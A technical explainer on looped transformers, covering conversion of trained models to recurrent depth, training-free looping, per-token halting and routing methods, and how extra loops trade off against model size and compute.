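Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have tried to add a loop to an already trained one. McLeish and colleagues began with conventional models of about one billion parameters. For TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, they used the first four layers as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the looped core and the last four as the coda. They discarded the six layers between the prelude and the core, which left about 700 million parameters, not counting the token tables. Like Huginn, the converted model starts from random noise, receives the input again on every loop and trains with random loop counts and truncated gradients.

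McLeish and colleagues changed the recipe in two main ways. They raised the average loop count gradually during training, so the early steps took less computation. For the same total computation, this gave a much better model than using the full average from the start. They also added a "healing" phase of training on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, because removing six layers damages a model's general command of language. They then trained the model on 26 billion tokens that mixed web text with instruction and mathematics data. Healing raised the converted model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 32.7% to 37.7%.

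The next table compares the healed model with an unmodified TinyLlama that received the same additional training. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, 1 loop | 31.6 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 9.7 |
| Converted, 32 loops | 37.7 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
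| TinyLlama, no loop | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 |

The converted model can run at different depths. It is much worse than its parent at one loop and somewhat better at 32 loops, where it performs 264 layer applications compared with the parent's 22.

This model's average loop count in training was four. If the counts were as spread out as Huginn's, fewer than one batch in 10,000 would have reached 32. The model still worked at 32 loops, eight times its training average, which is good evidence that training with random counts teaches the loop to settle. But comparing one loop with 32 doesn't show whether the loops far beyond the average add anything, because the first few could account for the whole difference.

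Starting from a finished model also saves a lot of training. McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models of the same shape on 120 billion tokens, one built from the layers of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and one from random weights. Extrapolating from the two loss curves, they estimate that the model built from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

Conversion can also produce a model with a fixed depth. McLeish and colleagues describe an earlier converted model that used only two or three passes and performed worse when it looped more. Another group trained its converted models at a fixed number of loops.

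Z.ai chose a fixed number of passes for GLM-5.4 in November 2026. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than conventional ones given the same computation, so it adapted its existing GLM-5 to the two-pass design. Z.ai reports the largest improvements in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long texts.

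Some accounts of GLM-5.4 mention about 10% extra training cost. That figure comes from a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter test model, as the Belarusian site kv.by also reports, and the figure for GLM-5.4 itself may differ. Z.ai also says GLM-5.4 is on a level with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but when it released the model on 23 November, it had not published full benchmark tables or the weights. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai's next model will have both more parameters and greater depth.

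Conversions with much less training have mostly failed. Sukthanker and Cameron note that the successful ones used tens of billions of tokens to learn the loop. They tried a method called anchored recurrent depth on a model with four billion parameters, using 50 million tokens. Like LoopFormer, it pulls the predictions of shallow runs towards those of the deepest run. It also keeps the one-pass output close to the original model's and rewards the model when a second pass makes the correct answer more likely. When applied to a finished reasoning model, the method lowered average accuracy to 51.0%, compared with 60.3% for a copy that had the same training without the loop. Accuracy fell further with each extra pass. The method made no significant difference when applied before the model had learned to reason.

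### Looping with no training at all

The cheapest option is to leave the weights alone. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that plainly repeating layers in a finished model ruins its output, and that smaller steps avoid this. If g is the block of repeated layers, x the hidden state and K the number of loops, the basic update is

x ← x + (1/K) × (g(x) − x)

Each loop moves the state 1/K of the way towards the block's normal output. If the block normally adds 12 and K is 3, each loop adds about 4. The block recalculates the direction on each loop, so the end point shifts a little, but the total distance stays about the same.

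The method's standard recipe repeats the four middle layers and blends the result with the output of a normal single pass. It raised the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 57.1% to 59.8%. Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 scores rose by more than 0.3 points, six fell by more than 0.3 points, and the other 12 stayed within that range. A version of the method remained stable up to 24 loops.

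Luck may account for part of these gains if Chen and colleagues picked the best of several configurations. They state that they used a single recipe without tuning it for each test, but they also describe the headline results as the best configuration for each model family. In the cleanest experiment, they fixed the choice of layers before scoring anything. Scores on eight tests rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

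The largest gain is therefore smaller for the 30-billion-parameter model than for the four-billion one, but the trend is less clear on the tests used for both models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.0 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. On CommonsenseQA, it was 1.1 points for both. Sukthanker and Cameron tried the method on an eight-billion-parameter model and found no significant gain on two sets of mathematics problems.

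A later attempt, *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (Digisensus, Vilnius, October 2026), tested Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters. None of the settings tested raised either model's accuracy by more than noise.

The result for the 27-billion-parameter model is stronger than the one for Flash-Next. Digisensus tested five looped settings on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, and every one scored 0.15 to 0.59 points below the normal model. Repeating the test on the normal model changed its accuracy by only 0.06 points, so a gain of a full point would have stood out. On a set of 2,000 questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points with two loops, 1.25 with four and 1.7 with six. For Flash-Next, Digisensus tried 34 settings on 1,000 questions each. The best gained 0.7 points, well within what chance would produce, and the gain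 disappeared on new questions. However, a sample of 1,000 questions could easily miss an improvement of half a point.

Two problems almost misled the researchers. In an early version of the software, a counter stuck after the loop and stopped later layers from saving information about the prompt. If the researchers had missed this bug, looping would have looked harmful. Later, looping made the model more likely to begin its reply with any answer letter, right or wrong, which looked like a improvement in choosing the correct one. With plain repetition of one block, the combined probability of the answer letters rose by 7.75 percentage points, but the correct letter's share of that total rose by only 0.15.

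This wasn't an exact replication. Chen and colleagues gave their models five worked examples before each MMLU-Pro question, while Digisensus gave none and scored only the first token of the reply. Most layers in the Qwen3.8 models are also of a newer type that keeps a running memory of the text, and the software had to save and restore that memory around each pass. The original gains on small models may still be real, but neither model Digisensus tested showed any benefit. Some other findings did carry over, including the advantage of small steps over plain repetition.

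### Adjustable models and deeper fixed ones

Training a model at varied loop counts makes its depth adjustable. The training can start from scratch or from an existing model, but so far it has taken billions of tokens.

| Route | Loop counts in training | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary looped model | One | Only that count, reliably |
| Fully Looped Transformer | One | Lower counts, if it trained at 9 or 12 |
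| Huginn | Random, averaging about 32 | Any count, with the best support inside the training range |
| LoopFormer | The maximum, plus a random lower count | Any count up to the maximum |
| Retrofitted recurrence | Random, with a rising average | Any count, with little known about gains far above the average |
| GLM-5.4 | Two passes | Nothing, the depth is fixed |
| Training-free looping | None | Any count, with little or no gain |

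Raising K in training-free looping adds little real depth, though the method looks adjustable because the operator can set K to 2 or 24 and still get sensible text.

LoopFormer has a maximum depth, so a tester can try every loop count up to it. Huginn and the retrofitted models have no built-in maximum, so there are always higher loop counts that a tester hasn't tried.

A model trained to run at one fixed depth can also be converted to run at many. TinyLlama had trained on 3 trillion tokens before McLeish and colleagues converted it, and the conversion took about 50 billion more, less than 2% as many, although each token took more computation. They have shown this only for models of about one billion parameters. Mynavi News reports that Z.ai intends to release GLM-5.4's weights once it has finished its safety measures. Anyone with enough computing power could then try the same conversion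 on a model several hundred times larger.

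## Who or what sets the number of loops

The operator of an adjustable-depth model can set one loop count for a whole request. The software can also set it for each token while the model runs, by testing whether the predictions have settled or by using a trained gate or router.

### One count for the whole request

An operator can set a single count, such as 32 loops in Huginn, for every token in the prompt and the answer. This is easy to record, but the model then uses as much computation on an obvious next word as on the result of a sum. An operator can also use two counts within one answer. Geiping and colleagues point out that Huginn can draft several tokens with few loops and then check them with more, reusing the states from the draft.

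### Stopping when the prediction settles

Huginn can also stop separately for each token, with no extra training. After every loop, the software computes a next-token prediction and compares it with the one from the loop before. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two predictions are identical. Looping stops when the divergence falls below 0.0005.

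Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and four successive loops give "Paris" probabilities of 70%, 90%, 91% and 91.5%. The step from 70% to 90% gives a divergence of more than 0.1. The step from 90% to 91% gives about 0.0006, which is still slightly too large to stop. The last step gives about 0.00015, so the model stops looping on this token after the fourth loop.

Geiping and colleagues tried this rule on questions from several MMLU subjects. Huginn stopped soonest on high school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios. On a conversation benchmark, early stopping lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

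Stopping early leaves gaps in the key-value cache. If one token stops after six loops, it has no entry for a later token to use on loop seven, so the software substitutes its entry from loop six. This works because every loop computes keys and values with the same weights.

The rule detects that a prediction has stopped changing, but the prediction may still be wrong. Some tools apply the same idea to the hidden state. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* describes the deep equilibrium network, an older design, as in effect halting when its hidden states converge.

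That kind of test, as the 2024 paper describes it, might never end the loop on some of Huginn's tokens, because their states circle in a repeating pattern instead of settling. A test on predictions can still end the loop if the circling doesn't affect the output. With either test, the operator needs to set a maximum number of loops.

### Adding up halting probabilities

A trained component can also end the loop. At each loop, a small halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. The software adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches a threshold. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced this method for an older kind of network and set the threshold at 0.99. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied it to each token in a transformer.

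The table follows two tokens with invented halting probabilities.

| Loop | Harder token | Running total | Easier token | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.20, stop |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.15, stop | | |

In Graves's version, the output is a weighted average of the states from all the loops. Each loop's weight is its halting probability, except that the last loop's weight is whatever brings the total to 1. The harder token's weights are therefore 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, and the easier token's are 0.70 and 0.30. The Universal Transformer blends the states slightly differently, and it copies the easier token's state unchanged through loops 3 and 4 so that the harder token can still attend to it.

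Without a penalty, training pushes the network to use as many loops as it can, because more loops mean fewer errors. Graves therefore added a cost to the training loss:

cost = τ × (number of loops + weight of the last loop)

The penalty is 4.2τ for the harder token and 2.3τ for the easier one. The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), the later method PonderNet was a response to this instability, and many later versions of the Universal Transformer omitted adaptive halting.

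Graves also tried penalising the expected number of loops, treating each output of the halting unit as the chance of stopping at that loop, but the network learned to keep the expected number low while still running many loops. For example, if the unit outputs 0.98 at the first loop, just under the threshold, 0 at the next eight, and 1 at the tenth, the expected number of loops is (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 10) = 1.18, but the network runs ten. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02, but the network could compensate by making the numbers in that state very large. An average computed from halting probabilities can therefore be much lower than the number of loops a model runs.

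*Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) reports that adjusting the threshold after training saved computation while maintaining performance.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro's gate also produces a probability after each pass, but it means something different: the chance of stopping now if the token hasn't stopped already. Writing this as λ, the chance of stopping at pass t is

p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

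The fourth and last pass gets all the remaining probability. The software adds up the probabilities pass by pass and exits at the first pass where the total reaches a threshold q.

| Pass | Gate output λ | Chance of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The token exits at pass 2 when q is 0.5, at pass 3 when q is 0.8, and at pass 4 when q is 0.9. The software does not choose the exit pass at random, and the prediction comes only from that pass, not from an average across passes.

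Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, the gate and the language model learned together, with this loss for each token:

loss = Σ p(t) × loss(t) − β × H(p)

Here loss(t) is the prediction error after pass t. H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when all four exits are equally likely, and β sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the gate would drift towards always using the last pass, because later passes usually predict better. The gate therefore gives them more weight, which gives them more training and improves their predictions further.

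In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. They measured I, the amount by which the latest pass had reduced a token's prediction error, counting any increase as zero. The gate's target probability of continuing was

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No improvement gives 0.44, although Zhu and colleagues describe the target as close to 0 when the model should stop. Taken literally, the formula never gives the gate a strong instruction to stop. It also rewards continuing when the last pass helped, which doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

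The second stage still helped. On MMLU, the gate reached 66% accuracy at an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 64% after the first stage alone. Running all four passes on every token gave 67.35%. At two to three passes, a simple rule that stops when the hidden state changes little came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

The gate saves computation only if the software skips the remaining passes. Raschka reports that Ouro's released code on Hugging Face runs all the configured passes and then selects an output. With that code, a token from Ouro 2.6B that "exits" at pass 2 still goes through 192 layer applications, not 96. If the code also keeps the keys and values from the unused passes, those passes can influence later tokens.

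Variable depth also caused problems in reinforcement learning, where developers need to generate large amounts of text quickly. Zhu and colleagues used fast generation programs that require every token to take the same path. They first tried running four passes and simulating the early exits afterwards, then tried training with four passes throughout, but neither improved the model. The model trained with four passes throughout still exited early in use when this helped, and they don't know why.

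### Routing tokens to different depths

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small component called a router together with the model from the start. They tested two kinds of routing.

In expert-choice routing, the router scores the tokens before each loop, and only the highest-scoring tokens go through that loop. A token that drops out can't return. With a maximum of three loops, all the tokens go through the first loop, two thirds through the second and one third through the third. For a text of 12 tokens, that makes 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 token loops, compared with 36 if every token looped three times. The developer fixes the total number of token loops, and the router determines which tokens get more of them.

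Ranking tokens requires comparing them with the rest of the text. During training the whole text is available, so whether a token gets another loop can depend on words that come after it. But when the model generates text, those words don't exist yet. Bae and colleagues address this by training an auxiliary router, or adding a term to the loss, so that the model can identify which tokens should get another loop without seeing what follows.

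In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token one, two or three loops at the start. *MoR-MLLM* (2026), which applies both token-choice and expert-choice routing to models that handle more than text, describes this as committing to a depth. The assignment doesn't depend on later words, but the router may send too many tokens to the same depth, so training usually needs an extra mechanism to spread them out. The router also has to estimate a token's difficulty before any looping, whereas expert-choice routing can use the state after each loop.

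Routing also affects the key-value cache. In one version, each loop stores keys and values only for the tokens that go through it, so a token in the third loop can attend only to tokens that also reached it. In another version, every loop reuses the keys and values from the first.

### Early exit in ordinary transformers

A conventional model can also vary its depth, by stopping before its last layer. A 32-layer model might predict an easy token from the hidden state after layer 20. Geiping and colleagues note that this usually requires a model trained for early exits, or one with an additional trained output at every layer. Bae and colleagues add that the separate training can reduce performance.

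The cache is also harder to handle than in Huginn. A token that exits at layer 20 leaves no keys and values for layers 21 to 32, and the entries from layer 20 are a poor substitute because each layer computes its keys and values with different weights.

Early exit can only reduce depth. No token goes through more than 32 layers, whatever stopping rule the operator sets, so a test at full depth covers the deepest computation the model can perform in one forward pass. In a looped model, the operator can also change the maximum depth. Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro for up to eight passes, twice its final training maximum, although its benchmark scores mostly fell beyond four.

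### How well gates allocate depth

Many tokens don't benefit from extra loops, so there is plenty of room for selective looping. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding loops to a conventional model with 1.7 billion parameters and measuring each token's prediction error before and after the extra loops. In a version built like Ouro, a second pass made almost no difference for 52.3% of tokens and made predictions worse for 21.7%, so only about a quarter improved. In a version built like Huginn, about half improved between the first loop and the third.

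Trained gates set more loops for harder questions. Dehghani and colleagues tested the Universal Transformer on questions about short stories. It averaged 2.3 loops per token when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three.

But simple rules often do as well. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. They trained some models jointly with a gate, and others with no gate but with fixed weights on the predictions from every loop. After training, the gateless models stopped looping when their best answer led the runner-up by a large enough margin. With the better set of fixed weights, they reached 98% accuracy at an average of 1.5 loops. Under the matching setup, the models with gates needed 2.8 to 3.6 loops to reach 95%, and none reached 98%.

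To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the model trained with fixed weights but did not improve the model trained jointly with a gate. The gates were therefore capable enough, but joint training had produced worse intermediate states, because the gate's probabilities also determine how much training each loop's prediction receives.

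Their results for Ouro are closer. They compared its gate with the best simple rule on six tests and two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were small, and each comes from a single run. Popescu and colleagues also estimate that the gate would make Ouro-1.4B run 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four of the tests if the software stopped early.

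You et al. get better results from a gate, the component that determines after each loop whether a token continues, by training it on what the next loop would do. When a token stops during training of their model, TaH2, the software runs one more loop to measure whether it would have helped. With a maximum of two loops, TaH2 averaged 40.6% on ten benchmarks and used 1.21 times the computation per token of a model without loops, so roughly a fifth of tokens got the second loop. A version that looped every token twice used 1.99 times the computation and scored slightly lower, at 39.4%.

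TaH2 trains its gate and model together, which Popescu et al. found harmful. But its gate also learns directly from the measured gains, and the model trains at the depths where its tokens stop. You et al. blame the weaker results of their Ouro-style gate on the model having trained only at full depth. Both explanations imply that a gate works well only if the states at the early exits are good enough to use. The criticism of full-depth training applies less to the original Ouro, whose first stage trained the predictions from all four passes.

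Gates can also control layers individually. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) gave each of a model's 12 layers its own halting component and allowed up to three, five or seven repeats per layer, with no penalty for looping. The later layers came to use more repeats than the early ones, but only after the model had learned basic language skills. The model has about 200 million parameters, which is too few to establish where larger models should loop. The repeat counts are also expected values. The published formula averages over all the permitted repeats, so a layer with a low count may still compute every one.

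### Recording a depth that varies

When the operator sets one loop count, you can calculate every token's depth from that count and the model's layer counts. With a convergence test, a gate or a router, depth differs between tokens in the same answer, so one figure can't describe the run. In Ouro 2.6B, each token exits after 48, 96, 144 or 192 layer applications, so an average of 2.5 passes gives 120 layer applications per token, a depth that no token has.

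The average number of passes also changes with the task and the threshold. In Popescu and colleagues' tests, the gate in Ouro-1.4B averaged 2.65 passes on ARC-Challenge and 3.94 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, with a separate threshold for each. To reconstruct how deeply such a model computed, an investigator would need to know the number of passes for each token, the stopping threshold, the maximum number of passes, and whether the software actually stopped at the recorded exit.

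## What extra loops gain and what they cost

Extra loops usually raise a looped model's scores up to about the depth used in training, and most of the gain comes from the first few loops. The same computation could instead go into a larger model, more training data or a longer written answer, so whether extra loops are worth running depends on how much those alternatives would help.

### Scores at different loop counts

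The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent on five tests. SciQ's science questions mostly require recalling one fact. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| SciQ | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
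| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

On these scores, Huginn gained another 6 points on HellaSwag between eight loops and 16, then only half a point more by 32, although its developers describe its HellaSwag performance as close to its peak at eight loops.

Word problems benefit from more loops. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt and written reasoning in the answer, Huginn solved none of the problems at one loop and 42% at 32. A version with averaged weights reached 47% at 64 loops. Scores on every task eventually level off, but they do so later on harder tasks. They also level off later when the prompt contains more worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, this happened after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one, and about 32 with 25 to 50.

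Ouro has a lower peak. Zhu and colleagues ran the base model and a "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning, at one to eight passes. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, and AIME is a competition for strong American high school students.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
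| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

The second pass accounts for most of the improvement, and the fourth adds little. Beyond four passes, the base models lose only a few points, but the larger Thinking model loses almost half its OlympiadBench score by the eighth. One likely reason is that making each prediction slightly worse hardly affects the answer to a multiple-choice question but can ruin a solution that runs to thousands of tokens. A quick multiple-choice test could therefore miss most of the damage from a wrong depth setting.

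Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with eight passes for the first 3 trillion tokens, then cut the number to four because training was unstable. Ouro therefore had some early training on passes five to eight, but the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens evidently fitted its weights to four passes.

### Why loops help reasoning more than recall

Training stores facts in a model's weights, and running the same weights again adds no storage. But a second pass can build on the result of the first. Suppose a model has learned that A's instructor is B and that B's teacher is C, and it has to name the teacher of A's instructor without writing out intermediate steps. It has to find B before it can look up B's teacher. If the layers that store the second fact come before the layers that find B, an ordinary model has already passed them by the time it finds B, while a looped model runs them again and can look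 up C.

Zhu and colleagues tested storage and multi-step work separately in small models. To test storage, they trained models with 1 to 40 million weights to memorise biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 imaginary people. Each biography gave five attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The models stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran their layers once or four times.

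The multi-step task was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and give only the remainder after division by 23, with no written working. For (4 × 7) + 10, which is 38, the correct output is 15. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the longest expressions it trained on.

| Distinct layers × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
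| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Three layers looped four times take as many layer applications as 12 distinct layers, and they did far better on the longest expressions. This is probably because the same rules apply at every level of an expression, so a looped model can learn them once, while a conventional model has to learn them separately in several layers. But six layers looped twice did worse than 12 distinct layers on expressions with 16 operations.

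Evidence from ordinary language is less clear. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) summarises earlier tests by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who compared looped models with unlooped ones that used the same amount of computation. The looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but equal or better on reasoning tests. But in their own experiments, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on math word problems or simple reasoning tasks. They suggest that training text with more reasoning might reveal one.

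When Huginn's developers added a relevant fact to each question in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the model's score rose 11 points, from 38.2% to 49.2%. The unlooped model Pythia-12B gained 12.6 points from the same help, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of looping. The developers take Huginn's gain as a sign that it has memorised less but can reason about what it reads.

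### Equal weights, equal training or equal running cost

A looped model can look excellent or mediocre depending on which unlooped model it competes with.

A looped model usually outperforms an unlooped model with the same number of weights because it does more computation. Huginn's developers trained a single-pass version that went through the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the single-pass version solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn, at 32 loops, solved 10.2%. On SciQ, the scores were 73.2% and 80.6%. But Huginn performed 132 layer applications per token and the single-pass version performed eight. This comparison is useful to developers limited mainly by memory for weights, such as those who want to run a model on a phone.

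For the same amount of computation, an unlooped model can be several times larger than a looped one. Zhu and colleagues say that Ouro 1.4B performs about as well as Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights. Ouro scored higher on MATH500, a set of competition problems (82.4% against 59.6%), and lower on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). But four passes over 1.4 billion weights take more arithmetic than one pass over 4 billion, so Ouro needs less memory for its weights but more computation. Ouro and Qwen3 also learned from different data, and the later stages of Ouro's training were heavy in mathematics and code.

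In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped and unlooped models on the same 310 billion tokens to remove the difference in data. One unlooped model, with 3.9 billion weights, took about as much computation to run as a looped model with 1.4 billion weights at three passes. *InfuseLoop* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unlooped model equalled or beat the looped one on all 12 benchmarks.

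If a looped and an unlooped model are trained with the same amount of compute, the developer of the unlooped model can use the compute that loops would have taken to add weights or train on more text. Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much worse the looped model does as a result.

### How much one more loop is worth

Every model in the main experiment applies a layer 20 times per token. The first two and last two layers each run once. The 16 applications in between come from 16 distinct layers run once each, eight layers looped twice, four looped four times, or two looped eight times. At the same width, all four designs do nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but the looped ones have fewer weights.

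Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 such models and fitted one formula to their prediction error on unseen text:

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights outside the loop, N_rec the number inside it, r the loop count and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The part in brackets is the model's effective size, the number of weights an unlooped model would need to reach the same loss on the same number of tokens.

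The exponent φ (phi) measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding distinct blocks. A value of 1 would mean that four loops through a block are as good as four distinct blocks, and a value of 0 would mean that the extra loops add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Take their model with 410 million weights and four loops. It has eight distinct layers of about 50 million weights each, four outside the loop and four inside, plus a small adapter that this calculation leaves out. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89,

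effective size = 201 million + (1.89 × 201 million) ≈ 580 million

computation = 201 million + (4 × 201 million) ≈ 1 billion

The model therefore predicts text as well as an unlooped model with 580 million weights, but training it takes as much compute as training an unlooped model with a billion.

Each extra loop also adds less than the one before. By the same formula, a block looped twice is worth 1.38 distinct blocks, one looped four times 1.89, and one looped eight times 2.60. At equal training compute, the looped models' loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the unlooped models' at two loops, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher at eight. The gap showed no sign of closing when Schwethelm and colleagues trained one pair of models with about 20 times as much computation as the largest in the main experiment. The four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the unlooped model's.

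The value of φ depends on how developers build and train the loop. Working backwards through only the last half of the loops, a version of the shortcut used for Huginn, lowered φ to 0.38. The looped models' loss still improved, because the shortcut saved about 30% of the training computation, which allowed training on more text. Replacing the adapter with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the hidden state from loop to loop and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. In the worked example, the effective size would be about 540 million weights at 0.38 and 700 million at 0.65. With hyperconnections, the two-loop model matched or beat the unlooped one at some training budgets, although the unlooped model might also have improved with the same change.

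The formula probably fails at high loop counts. As r grows, r^φ grows without limit, whereas Huginn's scores level off. Schwethelm and colleagues describe it as an approximation for the range before that happens. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) has a formula with a ceiling:

effective size = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

N is the total number of weights, N_loop is the number inside the loop, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. The gain can't exceed κ₁ × N_loop, however many loops the model runs.

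### Equal computation and equal weights

In a conventional design, a looped model has fewer weights than an unlooped model that uses the same amount of computation, so the unlooped model may perform better simply because it can store more. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other groups, avoids this problem by using mixture-of-experts models. Each token uses only a few of a layer's experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks, so adding experts adds weights but very little computation per token.

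One unlooped model in the study has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To compensate for the six extra applications, its hidden states are cut to 1,056 numbers. This also makes each expert smaller, so the looped model has 288 experts per layer to keep the total number of weights about the same. Compared with the unlooped model, it uses 2.9% more computation per token and has 0.4% more weights, and its key-value cache is within 4% of the original size.

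Looping helped when all three budgets were matched. *SMELT* trained pairs of models at four sizes, the largest with 54 billion weights, and fitted separate curves for how loss falls as training compute grows. Looped models trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations needed 6.8% to 10.0% less training compute to reach the same loss, and those trained with 10²¹ needed 14.7% to 18.0% less. Looping helped most on code, and its advantage grew with longer texts and with more worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with Huginn, which used more loops when its prompt contained more examples.

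The 18.0% saving is real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8% to 28%. Extending the curves to 10²² operations gives savings of about 20% to 24%, but two of the three intervals reach zero. The models are matched on arithmetic and memory but not on running time. The looped model in the example runs 18 layers in sequence, while the model it is compared with runs 12, so the looped model may be slower even though its layers are narrower.

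*SMELT* and the work on φ are therefore compatible. Repeated layers help less than distinct ones, but a developer may still benefit from looping if restoring the missing weights takes few extra resources. A result from Lee and colleagues, cited in *SMELT*, supports this reading. They compared mixture-of-experts models with matched computation and cache, and the looped model, which had fewer weights, performed worse.

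| Comparison | Looped model's weights | Its computation per token | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn and its one-pass twin | Same | Far more | Looped |
| Marchenko and colleagues, three passes | About a third | About the same | Unlooped, or equal |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, four loops | About 41% | About the same | Unlooped |
| *SMELT*, two loops | Same | Same | Looped |

### Running the loops in parallel

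Extra passes can slow a model by more than the extra arithmetic suggests. You et al. timed a 1.7-billion-weight model on the 2026 AIME problems. Two passes on every token doubled the arithmetic, but answers took 2.35 times as long as without looping when the computer handled one request at a time, and 2.19 times as long when it handled four. With their gate, which gives only some tokens a second pass, answers took 1.34 and 1.30 times as long, respectively.

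Parallel looping tries to remove the delay. In a parallel loop transformer, the second loop on a token uses the first loop's result for the previous token, which is already available, instead of waiting for the first loop to finish on the same token. When the model reaches the last word of "The capital of France is", loop 1 processes "is" alone, loop 2 processes "is" combined with loop 1's result for "France", and loop 3 processes "is" combined with loop 2's result for "France". The chip can run all three loops together because none of them needs another's result for "is".

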